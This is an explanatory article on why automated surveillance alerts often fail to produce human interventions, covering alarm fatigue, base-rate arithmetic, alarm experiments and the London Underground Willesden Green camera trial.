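# Human response to automated alerts in surveillance systems: why detections often fail to become interventions

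## How an automated alert is supposed to become an intervention

An automated surveillance system uses software to search a sensor's output for an event of interest. The sensor may be a camera above a corridor, a microphone on a lamp post or a clip on a hospital patient's finger, and the event may be a fall, a gunshot or a drop in blood oxygen. A detection is the software's classification of something as that event. An alert is the message the system then sends to a person through a phone, tablet, screen or speaker; hospitals and industrial plants usually call it an alarm. Neither helps anyone until a person intervenes, which means taking an action that could change the outcome, such as entering a room, stopping a car or treating a patient.

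Surveillance cameras got automated alerts because people watching screens miss much of what happens on them. This weakness was known in industrial control rooms decades ago. *Alarm initiated activities* (Stanton, 1994) cited a growing body of research suggesting that people are poor at monitoring tasks. Software can check every frame from every camera, but people still have to do the rest of the work, and Stanton warned that people find a task harder when automation removes them from it and then brings them back in.

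### From detection to action

Suppose a man collapses at night in the corridor of a large public building, in view of a camera whose software detects people lying on the floor. For him to get help, eight steps have to succeed: detection, delivery of the alert to a device, noticing, verification, decision, handoff or dispatch, arrival, and action. Other writers divide the sequence differently. Stanton's version, based on reports from control desk engineers, is that they observe an alarm, accept it, analyse it, investigate if necessary, correct the fault, monitor the result and reset the alarm. *Surveillance Monitoring to Improve Patient Safety in Acute Hospital Care Units* (McGrath, Blike and Gale, 2023) names three points of failure when a hospital patient is getting worse: recognising the problem, relaying it to the care team, and reacting in time.

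Detection fails if the man falls behind a pillar or the light is too poor. It can also be slow by design. McGrath and colleagues describe a monitoring system for general wards that waits 15 seconds after a patient's blood oxygen crosses the threshold before it raises an alarm. The wait prevents alarms for brief dips, but it also delays the alarm in every real emergency. At one hospital, lowering the threshold to 80% cut the number of alarms by 88%, and adding the delay cut it by a further 71%.

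Delivering an alert is often simple, but it can fail. The US regulator of medical devices, the FDA (2025), warned people with diabetes that some users of glucose monitors and insulin pumps had not received or not heard alerts on their phones. The causes were a "do not disturb" setting, a missing permission, an app suspended after a period without use, wireless earphones that changed the volume, and an update to the phone's operating system. In such cases, a user can sleep through a dangerous fall in blood sugar even though the sensor is working correctly.

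After an alert reaches a device, someone still has to notice it. *Alarm Fatigue and Patient Safety* (Ruskin and Bliss, 2019) lists noise, lighting, competing tasks and distrust among the things that keep clinicians from noticing an alarm or responding to it. When Stanton asked operators why they missed alarms, they most often said that too many other alarms had masked them. People also tend to finish dealing with one fault before they turn to the next, even when the next is more urgent.

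Many systems require an acknowledgement, a button press that silences or closes an alert. A guard who silences an alert and carries on with a phone call has still acknowledged it. In process plants, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), the press stops the sound and turns a flashing light steady, but the light stays on until the condition has cleared. Stanton found that operators sometimes press "accept" just to stop the noise, and that in busy periods they press it repeatedly without reading the messages. A log of acknowledgements therefore records little more than when someone pressed a button. In an intensive care study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, about 58% of the nurses' responses counted as ineffective, which included silencing an alarm or switching it off without investigating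 the cause, responding late, and not responding at all.

Verification means finding out whether the alert is true. The guard checks the camera picture, which works if the picture is clear and the man is still in it. Elsewhere the check can be much harder, since an alarm shows only that some value has crossed a threshold. In Stanton's example of an overheating pump, the pump may be faulty, its storage vessel may be empty, the supply pipe may be blocked or leaking, or someone may have left a valve shut. The alarm is the same in each case, so the operator needs other information to identify the cause.

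The person who receives the alert then decides how to respond. In Stanton's account, control room operators choose between ignoring the alarm, monitoring the situation, trying a superficial fix and investigating the cause. They may see an abnormal value and do nothing because the evidence is too weak to act on, they are busy with another fault, or the value does not seem abnormal to them. Staffing also affects the decision. Nurses interviewed for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* said that when they were short-staffed, they responded first to emergency patients' alarms, which is sensible triage but leaves other patients' alarms waiting.

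The person who decides that an alert needs a response often has to send someone else. A handoff passes responsibility for an alert from the system to a person, or from one person to another, as when a guard radios a night porter and the porter agrees to look. A dispatch is a more formal handoff, in which a control room assigns a responder to an incident. Responsibility can be lost during a handoff even if nobody refuses it. Stanton lists wrongly assuming that a colleague has already taken the correct action as one source of operators' uncertainty, and sending an alert to six phones at once seems likely to encourage that assumption. The ward system that McGrath and colleagues describe notifies only the clinicians responsible for the patient and escalates the alarm if necessary. The nurses in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* likewise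 wanted their hospitals to assign responsibility for alarms to particular people.

Arrival time depends on distance, doors and traffic, which better software won't change. *Timing is survival* (Johansen, Krumsvik and Slettvoll, 2026) reports mean ambulance response times for four Norwegian municipalities, ranging from 10.2 minutes in the city of Bergen to 32.8 minutes in the island municipality of Lurøy.

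The responder must also be able to help on arrival. If the man's heart has stopped, the porter needs to know how to give chest compressions and where to find a defibrillator, the device that shocks a heart back into rhythm. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Pagnoni, Bolognesi and colleagues, 2026) reports that many cardiac arrests happen near a defibrillator that nobody fetches, and that many public devices are inside buildings that close at night.

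### Four results, and what an action rate hides

An alert that stops somewhere along this chain has not necessarily failed, because not every alert calls for a response. A false alert reports an event that did not happen, as when the software mistakes a coat on the corridor floor for a person. A nuisance alert is technically correct but calls for no action, as when the person on the floor is an electrician reaching for a socket. Ruskin and Bliss give a hospital example, in which the low-pressure alarm from a catheter in a patient's artery goes off because somebody has inflated a blood pressure cuff. An actionable alert reports an event to which someone should respond, such as the man's collapse.

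Engineers would prefer every alert to be actionable. The international standard for alarm systems in process plants defines an alarm as signalling a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response" (quoted in Institution of Chemical Engineers [IChemE], 2021). Surveillance systems in use fall well short of that, so each alert can end in one of four ways.

| | Someone acts | Nobody acts |
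|---|---|---|
| **The alert is actionable** | Rightly acted on | Wrongly ignored |
| **The alert is false or a nuisance** | Wrongly acted on | Rightly dismissed |

The action rate is the share of alerts followed by a recorded action. It doesn't distinguish responses to actionable alerts from responses to false alarms. Suppose two buildings each have 100 alerts a week, of which 10 are actionable, and both have an action rate of 10%. In one, the guards respond to the 10 actionable alerts and dismiss the other 90. In the other, they respond to 10 false alarms triggered by coats and electricians, and fail to respond to the 10 actionable alerts, each of which is for a person on the floor.

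*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of the warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug electronically. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of the warnings, depending on the study, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. In one study, doctors overrode 78% of warnings about doses for patients with poor kidney function, and reviewers found only 29% of the overrides justified. Doctors in another study overrode a similar share of outpatient allergy warnings, 81%, but reviewers found 94% of those overrides justified. The override rates alone would not have revealed this difference.

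Pharmacists, physicians or nurses told them apart by going back to the patients' charts and comparing each override with published guidance, and they agreed with one another well. A surveillance system needs something equivalent to the charts, such as saved footage, an incident report or a hospital record. Without it, nobody can say how many of the unanswered alerts mattered. Even with it, someone has to judge whether a correct dismissal was more than luck, because a guard who dismisses every alert without looking will have "rightly dismissed" all the false ones. The table also leaves out events that never raised an alert, and counting those takes a separate source of information.

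### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The share of alerts that report a real event, shown in the table's upper row, is called the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how rare the event is. Three quantities determine it: the base rate *b*, which is the share of scenes that contain the event; the sensitivity *s*, the share of real events that the software flags; and the false positive rate *q*, the share of ordinary scenes that it flags.

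Positive predictive value = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *q* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose a set of cameras produces 10,000 scenes a day, of which 5 contain a real event. The software flags 99% of real events and 1% of ordinary scenes, so the vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. It will raise 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 true alerts a day and 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95 false ones, which means only about 4.7% of alerts are real.

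Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the positive predictive value only to 4.8%. The false positive rate matters much more, and it would have to fall from 1% to about 0.05% for half of all alerts to be real. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which deals with tools for predicting rare violence, expresses the requirement as a likelihood ratio, *s* divided by *q*, which is how many times more likely a tool is to flag a true case than an ordinary one. At a base rate of 1%, the ratio must be at least 99 for half the flags to be correct. The camera software in the example has a ratio of exactly 99, but its events are twenty times rarer, so it would need a ratio of 1,999. The bound applies to any method of classification, including human judgement.

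People find it hard to believe that a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false positives. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard medical example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Even physicians shown such figures often give the sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) when asked for the predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct). A manager who hears that a camera system "detects 99% of falls" may well make the same mistake and conclude that staff who doubt its alerts are careless.

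Requiring more evidence before raising an alert can still leave most alerts false. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that tracks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited, and flags anyone who matches a suspicious pattern on at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching on any one attribute. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>, but the chance of matching *any* 15 of the 1,000 is 0.0226%, which would produce about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. If the city also had ten genuine targets and the system flagged them all, about 4% of its alerts would be correct. Pollanen assumes that people's matches are independent of one another. A large public gathering would break that assumption and could increase the number of false alerts.

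Designers mostly choose to have detectors flag too much rather than too little, because missing an emergency brings worse publicity, and usually does more harm, than sending someone to check a false alarm. Makers of medical equipment, as Ruskin and Bliss note, deliberately choose sensitive default settings to avoid missing true events, so most alarms have a low predictive value and staff often ignore them.

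At 105 alerts a day, staff receive one about every 14 minutes, day and night. In a process plant, the IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes per alarm to assess it, correct the problem and see the plant recover. It treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood that one person can't manage. At ten minutes each, 105 alerts would take 17 and a half hours. Glancing at a camera picture is much quicker, perhaps half a minute, but 105 glances would still take about 52 minutes a day, nearly all of it spent looking at coats.

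After many alerts that needed no action, people can start responding more slowly or less often, which is called alarm fatigue. For example, a nurse might run to the first alarms of a shift but walk to the fortieth. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of the term and 27 different methods of measuring it. Many descriptions also include emotional strain and sensory overload. "Fatigue" may not always be the right word. If 19 alerts in 20 are false, a nurse who finishes giving a drug before answering the next one may be judging the odds correctly.

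Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting when the system alerts, as when a guard walks to the corridor because the tablet has buzzed. Reliance is assuming that all is well when the system is silent, as when a guard stops glancing at the screens because the tablet has not buzzed all night. When alerts are false, compliance wastes staff time. Reliance is dangerous when the software misses an event, since nobody else may be looking.

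### Chained steps and a fixed deadline

If responding to a real emergency takes five steps, and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). About four in ten real emergencies then get no effective response, though no single step looks bad. With all eight steps at 90%, the success rate drops to 43%. A perfect detector would raise the five-step rate only from 59% to 66%, because the other four steps would still fail as often as before. For the five-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

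The steps are probably not independent. A night shift that is two people short will be slower to notice alerts, quicker to dismiss them and later to arrive. If the average success rate at each step stays the same, a chain whose steps tend to fail together succeeds more often than the 59% expected under independence. However, its failures are concentrated on bad nights.

The delays at each step add up. For the man in the corridor, suppose the software waits 15 seconds before it sends the alert and the guard looks at the tablet 20 seconds later. Opening the picture and making sense of it takes 40 seconds, deciding what to do takes 15, reaching the porter by radio takes 45, and the porter's walk takes two minutes. The whole response takes 4 minutes and 15 seconds, even though nobody has been slow.

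If the man has stopped breathing because his heart has stopped, the delay may already be too long. Pagnoni and colleagues write that irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes without circulation unless someone starts chest compressions. They also cite a study of cardiac arrests in Las Vegas casinos, where 74% of victims survived if the first shock came within three minutes of a witnessed collapse and 49% survived if it came later. Johansen and colleagues collect estimates that the chance of survival falls by 5–12% for each minute without treatment.

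The benefit of responding fades gradually rather than ending at a sharp deadline. The American Heart Association's *CPR within 10 minutes of cardiac arrest may improve survival* (2024) reports on 198,869 witnessed arrests in the United States. People who got chest compressions from a bystander within two minutes were 81% more likely to survive to leave hospital than people who got none, and even those who waited up to ten minutes were 19% more likely. These are registry comparisons, so the people who got quick help may have differed in other ways. Late help still seems much better than no help, so a slow response to a real alert is a partial failure.

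The time available to respond varies by event, and a stolen car can be out of reach before a free patrol is found. Verification is the awkward step in every case. The guard's 40-second check of the camera picture keeps the porter from running to a hundred false alerts a day, but it also accounted for about a sixth of the time it took to reach the man. Skipping the check makes sense if most alerts are real or a wasted trip matters little. When only 1 alert in 20 is real, few employers could provide enough staff to respond to every one, and sending an armed police officer to a false alert may itself do harm.

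## What experiments show about how people answer unreliable alarms

People watching camera footage without alerts miss a great deal. In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015) asked 42 full-time CCTV operators, and later 31 novices, to watch a 90-minute video and pick out four types of behaviour. The viewers detected half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms, so urging them to report more would also have produced more false alarms.

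This study only partly supports the claim that operators tire, although the security industry cites it as evidence. Barry Norton of Milestone Systems, a video management software company, presents its result alongside a warning that concentration can begin to decline after 20 to 30 minutes. As a group, the 42 professionals showed no vigilance decrement, meaning that their detection did not fall as the session went on. When the researchers divided them by the kind of surveillance they did at work, the generalists got worse during the session, as the novices did, but the specialists held steady for an hour and then improved. The 50% figure also appears to cover all 73 viewers, including the novices.

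Shorter shifts would therefore solve only part of the problem. Viewers may also miss events because of inattentional blindness, which *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer) defines as failing to detect something unexpected but clearly visible while attending to the scene. Software can flag events missed in this way.

### Response rates follow reliability

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

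When most alarms are false, matching produces more wrong decisions than ignoring every alarm. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. Someone who answers a random quarter of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. The second person also misses every emergency, so the best policy depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed event does harm *M* and a wasted response does harm *F*, answering every alarm is the better policy whenever the positive predictive value is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). When a missed emergency is 30 times as bad as a wasted response, that threshold is about 3%. Below the threshold, ignoring every alarm is better, and answering a random share is never better than both of these policies.

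An average response rate can also hide how individuals respond. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people on a simulated chemical plant. Participants did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system classified passing containers as good or faulty. They had five seconds to send a container for rework or let it pass. The system always flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. Only the frequency of faults varied between groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a group's alarms were true.

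In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half of the session, the group with 10% true alarms responded to about 16% of them, and the groups with 70% and 90% responded to nearly all. Individuals varied widely, although the group averages resemble probability matching. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically every one. A manager who knows only that a security team responds to half of its alerts therefore can't tell whether each member answers half of them or some members answer all and others none.

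### Checking and workload

The cry-wolf effect, in which people answer alarms slowly or not at all after many false ones, almost disappeared when participants could check the alarms. In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image of the heat distribution in a container, and the image always showed correctly whether the alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants checked most of them, and nobody ignored 90% or more of them.

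Participants made the best decisions when alarms were least reliable. They made the right choice on 98% of alarms in the group where only 10% were true, and on 87% in the group where 90% were true, because the second group often acted without checking. Checking more carefully left participants less time for their other task. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, they completed an average of 60.5 chemical orders, compared with 74.7 in the experiment without checks.

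Participants often accepted a 10% chance of reworking a good container but rarely accepted a 10% chance of letting a faulty one through, even though either error lost them two points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant scenario may have made missing a fault seem worse, or that people excuse their own mistakes more easily when they followed an alarm than when they ignored one.

For the third experiment, with 60 students, the researchers lengthened the check to about 14 seconds. Participants checked slightly less often, but only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In the fourth, another 60 students had the original eight-second check but also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. The cry-wolf effect returned. The group of 12 whose alarms were true 10% of the time now ignored most of them, and three of its members ignored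 more than 90%. When 30% of alarms were true, checking remained the most common response.

This suggests that, for a guard who receives camera alerts, a slight delay in opening the picture would do less harm than a second job, such as answering the phones at reception. The experiments provide little evidence about much harder checks, such as walking to another floor because the camera's view is blocked, which is a much greater burden than six more seconds at a screen.

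### Are false alarms worse than misses?

False alarms affect how people respond to alerts and may also affect what they do between alerts. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) reported that people used a warning system's information less than optimally, whether or not it was valid. The results suggested that trust in warnings might have two parts: compliance, which means responding to alerts, and reliance, which means taking silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Meyer later developed this into a theory in which false alarms mainly weaken compliance and misses mainly weaken reliance. If so, a camera system that raises many false alerts but misses nothing would make guards slower to respond but still free them from watching the screens.

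Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge deliberately made hard to read. The student had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alerts, and another had a voice alert that was always right. The third group's alert caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alert never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

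| Alert system | Average time to report a failure | Agreement with true alerts | Agreement with false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | – | – |
| Always right | 0.42 seconds | 96% | – |
| 32 false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 93% | 35% |
| 32 misses | 0.88 seconds | 100% | – |

The students with many false alarms still agreed with most true alerts, but they took more than four times as long to report a failure as students with a perfect system. They were also slower than students who had no alerts, and less accurate at telling failures from normal readings. Dixon and colleagues think they were slow because they were double-checking the gauge.

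Their joystick work also suffered, even before any alert sounded in a trial. This was more surprising, because their system never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the system was silent. False alarms had apparently weakened reliance as well as compliance. One explanation the researchers offer is that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until the end of the trial, if at all. After enough false alarms, people may decide that the whole system is poor and stop distinguishing between its two kinds of error.

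Other experiments complicate this conclusion. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance, although they had not designed their experiments to test for this. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. As the display produced more false alerts, the pilots complied less, but their tracking improved. Ignoring alerts and double-checking them both worsen the response to a real alert, but ignoring them frees attention for other work while double-checking uses it up, which may explain why the results differ.

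The evidence that false alarms do more harm than misses comes mainly from the gauge task. Joystick errors were higher with false alarms than with misses, but the difference was not statistically significant. A missed failure also had no consequences beyond the student's score and bonus. If a man collapses in a building, a guard who responds late because of earlier false alerts can still help him, but a guard who receives no alert may not know he is there.

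### Confidence scores and explanations

A camera system can show a confidence score with each alert so that staff can check the most likely emergencies first. Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013), in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, tested confidence information in a simulated system that helped people detect and track events on camera. They varied this information and measured how much participants relied on it, how hard they found the work and how well they did a second task. When the confidence information was reliable, workload fell and participants had more mental capacity to spare. That could leave more time for checking alerts, but a lighter workload does not necessarily mean that operators catch more incidents.

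Confidence information can mislead people when it is wrong. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), an experiment on decisions made with an AI helper, people who saw an explanation of the AI's confidence had about 36% higher odds of following its advice overall. They became more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI was overconfident, but less likely when it expressed an appropriate level of confidence. A camera system that displays "95%" whenever it mistakes a coat for a person could therefore be worse than one that displays no score. Buyers would need to check, preferably on their own cameras, whether about 95% of the alerts with that score are real.

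Training may also affect how well AI assistance works. In *Hybrid Security Systems*, trained and untrained people did surveillance tasks with and without it. Both groups were faster and found more targets with AI, but the untrained group also made more mistakes, while the trained group's rate of mistakes did not change.

More recent experiments measure reliance better. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of cyberattacks on drones, logs each operator's decision before and after they see the AI's output. Researchers can then count how often someone abandons a correct judgement for incorrect advice. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) similarly records when cybersecurity analysts change their first assessment of an alert after reading an explanation. A change may correct a mistake or introduce one,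 so the researchers also need to know which alerts were real, as they do in this experiment.

People find alerts harder to interpret when several events happen at once. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) tested how well people understood AI alerts in a time-critical task. Participants' beliefs about what had happened were less accurate for scenes with four events than for simpler ones, though they improved with practice. On average, the accuracy of their beliefs did not detectably depend on which of two alerting agents had assisted them.

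### Why air traffic controllers did not ignore true alerts

Air traffic control software projects the paths of aircraft and raises a conflict alert when two seem about to come closer than the rules allow. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) compared 495 real-world alerts with radar tracks to see which were true and what the controllers did. Overall, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

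Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at the centres with the most false alerts missed more true alerts or answered them later, as they would have if false alerts had produced a cry-wolf effect. Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but the additional ones did not appear to be true alerts. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

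The US Federal Aviation Administration ordered an earlier study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts, using voice recordings and computer data. Controllers at the centres that handle aircraft en route between airports made no response to 62% of the conflict alerts, but none of the unanswered alerts ended in an operational error, such as aircraft coming closer than the rules allow. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. Many other alerts were so brief that the controller must have already dealt with the problem or it must have resolved itself.

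Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts. They warned that so many could desensitise controllers and lead to poor responses to genuine alerts. Their data did not show this happening, but none of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, so they had no failures to analyse. This study and the later research may overlap, so they should not count as independent confirmation. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on the later research, covers five facilities, the same number of en route centres as in the earlier study, and Wickens had commented on the earlier analysis.

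The most plausible explanation for the controllers' good performance is that they were already watching the aircraft. They could check an alert against what they knew, which took less effort than checking a container did for the students in the chemical plant experiments. This advantage seems to depend on having a clear picture of the situation. When the conflict between two aircraft was harder to visualise, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with the alerts they received.

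The alerts were also more reliable than those in some of the experiments, with between 42% and 72% true, depending on the centre. An earlier experiment by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues describe, found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and slowed down when only 25% were. Reliability can't be the whole explanation, because the students in the gauge experiment slowed down even though 56% of their alerts were true. Still, the American result may not apply to much less reliable systems. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months and judged 313 false.

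Controllers also have years of training and responsibility for people's lives, which may make them more careful than students earning a bonus. Neither field study separated that effect from the others. A guard with a hundred cameras may be just as careful, but an alert is often the guard's first sign that anything has happened. In that respect, the guard is more like the students than like a controller who has been following two aircraft for several minutes.

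### What laboratory tasks leave out

Of the possible causes of poor responses, low reliability has the strongest evidence, because researchers randomly assigned people to more or less reliable alarms and saw their responses change accordingly. The evidence on workload and the chance to check alarms is slightly weaker, since it comes largely from comparing separate experiments by Manzey and colleagues. However, those experiments used similar participants, software and payments, and the differences in behaviour were large.

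The stakes were low in all of these experiments. Participants in the chemical plant experiments could earn a bonus of at most €15 for good performance. Experiments with more specialised participants can have similar limits. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, but each person only classified aircraft in ten survey scenarios.

The sessions were also short and full of events. The first chemical plant experiment had two main blocks of about 13 minutes each. Even in the group with the fewest faults, a faulty container arrived about every three minutes, whereas a night guard may wait months for a real collapse. During practice, the researchers also sounded a buzzer after each wrong decision. Guards don't get this feedback, so they learn more slowly how reliable the alerts are.

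Participants had no colleague who might already be dealing with the alarm, and nobody to persuade that it was real. They could check a container from their chairs and send it for rework with a couple of clicks.

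## Camera alerts on station staff's tablets: the London Underground trial of 2022–23

Between October 2022 and September 2023, Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, connected the security cameras at Willesden Green station in north-west London to software designed to detect passengers in difficulty, people in restricted areas and fare dodgers, among other things. Supervisors, who also had to run the station, could view the alerts on a dashboard on a desktop computer or an iPad. Most of the figures come from TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, written by the team that ran the trial ("PoC" stands for proof of concept).

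TfL wanted a station with many passengers and few staff. Willesden Green had about 25,000 entries and exits a day before the pandemic. Network Rail, which runs Britain's main railway lines, had tried similar software and found that a large central station caused engineering problems and that new cameras were expensive. TfL therefore kept Willesden Green's analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old, and fed the pictures from 24 of them into a processor at the station. The software blurred faces and did not use facial recognition.

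### What the cameras looked for

TfL started with 77 possible uses and rated 33 as high or medium priority. After discussions with station staff and specialists, it settled on 11, such as unauthorised access, unattended items and people who were injured or unwell. Each use had one or more triggers, which were the specific things the software had to recognise. TfL designed 21 of the 30 triggers to alert supervisors at once. The other nine covered crowd counts, prams, heavy luggage and fare evasion, and only supplied data for later analysis. Because of concerns about violence at work, TfL and the trade unions had agreed not to alert station staff to fare evasion.

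The software raised some alerts only after a delay, when someone had sat on a bench for more than 10 minutes or stood over the yellow line at the platform edge for more than 30 seconds. TfL's safeguarding specialists helped set these limits, some of which reflected behaviour before earlier suicide attempts.

Staff acted out the events, sometimes over many days, to train the software to detect them. In one simulation, a colleague walked down the stairs and fell, and the box the software had drawn around him turned from green to red. A police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun around the closed station. TfL had also hoped to detect aggression but lacked the training data, so it settled for detecting raised arms.

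### How many alerts reached staff

The software made more than 44,000 detections during the trial. About 25,000 went into the data for analysis, and just over 19,000 reached supervisors as real-time alerts.

| What the software detected | Number | Real-time alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 | No |
| Someone passing a platform-end gate | about 4,300 | Yes |
| Someone with a pram | 4,276 | No |
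| Someone passing a gate to an unused platform | about 2,700 | Yes |
| Someone over the yellow line | 2,194 | Yes |
| Someone on a bench for over 10 minutes | 1,953 | Yes |
| Unfolded bike or e-scooter | 644 | Yes, until switched off |
| Loitering in a safeguarding area | 433 | Yes |
| Passenger stranded at the gates or stairs | 127 | Yes |
| Unattended item | 76 | Yes |
| Raised arms | 66 | Yes |
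| Wheelchair | 59 | Yes |

These figures only approximate what happened at the station, because they include the simulations. They also don't quite add up, since the count for fare evasion alone exceeds the 25,000 detections supposedly kept for analysis.

The 19,000 alerts average 52 a day over 365 days. Transport for London puts the average at 55, which is one every 26 minutes around the clock, or about 18 in an eight-hour shift. If supervisors had also received the fare evasion alerts, the total would have been about 120 a day. The two kinds of gate accounted for about 37% of the real-time alerts, and long waits on a bench for about 10%.

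Fifty-five alerts a day is a manageable number, since a supervisor who spent half a minute on each would need less than half an hour in total. The problem is that each alert interrupts whatever the supervisor is doing, and most of the common ones described people doing nothing dangerous.

### A fall and an open gate

Suppose a passenger falls on the stairs at Willesden Green. The software detects a person on the floor and sends an alert to the supervisor's iPad. The supervisor opens it, looks at one or more still images and decides whether to go, send a colleague or keep watching. The supervisor can then choose one of three buttons, "Valid (Action Required)", "Valid (No Action Required)" or "Invalid", which correspond closely to actionable, nuisance and false alerts. If the supervisor acts, the action would probably be recorded in the station logbook or an electronic incident form, which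 are separate from the dashboard.

According to Transport for London (TfL), the system detected several falls in which passengers needed help. The same trigger also detected people sitting with their legs over the platform edge, and rough sleepers and beggars at the entrances. The software correctly detected people on the floor each time, but they needed very different responses. A passenger with legs over the edge might need an immediate announcement, while TfL says that early alerts about rough sleepers let staff watch the situation remotely and offer help. TfL does not say how many falls the system detected, how quickly anyone arrived, or whether staff already knew about them.

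An alert from a platform-end gate should be easier to interpret. The gates keep passengers out of staff areas, and supervisors had asked to know when someone went through one. They were expected to check the picture and send staff to the platform if it showed a passenger. TfL reports that alerts about passengers in non-public areas and on the track led supervisors to send staff, and it considers the gate alerts extremely useful.

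However, trains sometimes ended their journey at Willesden Green, and the driver had to help check that everyone had got off. At one gate, the software sent an alert every time a driver walked through. TfL had not realised how often this happened, and it removed the gate from the system after complaints. One of TfL's design principles was that the software could tell staff from passengers, yet TfL's example of an alert needing no action is a member of staff in a restricted area. The platform-end gates produced about 12 alerts a day, but TfL does not say how many involved passengers.

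Technical faults also kept some alerts from reaching the dashboard. A graphics processor failed once, and the system was offline for several days because a SIM card had used up its data allowance. The team only then developed reports to show quickly when cameras were offline.

### What supervisors did with the alerts

Supervisors acknowledged over 60% of the real-time alerts, or roughly 11,400, and left up to 7,600 without a response on the dashboard. They acknowledged only 36% of the safeguarding alerts, which were intended to prevent suicides and covered the yellow line, the benches and loitering. The rate for all other alerts, including those about gates, bicycles and litter, must therefore have averaged about 68%.

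Supervisors who didn't respond to an alert on the tablet may still have checked on the passenger. One could look at the platform camera, see a man eating a sandwich on a bench and leave the alert alone. Another could hurry to the platform and forget to record a response. But a supervisor who never looked would have left the same record. TfL gives no breakdown that would separate these cases, so the missing responses don't prove that staff neglected passengers at risk.

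Response times are no more helpful. TfL monitored the average but found that some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days later. It then set the system to acknowledge any unanswered alert automatically after an hour, which would have lowered the average without getting staff to passengers any sooner.

The best evidence that alerts led to action is that supervisors responded to more than 300 of them with an extra announcement telling passengers to stand behind the yellow line. If all of these alerts came from the yellow-line trigger, about one such alert in seven led to an announcement. An announcement takes seconds and doesn't require passing the task to a colleague, which may be why it is the one response that Transport for London (TfL) could count. TfL describes a "huge increase" in announcements over the trial but does not give the earlier number or say how many passengers stepped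 back.

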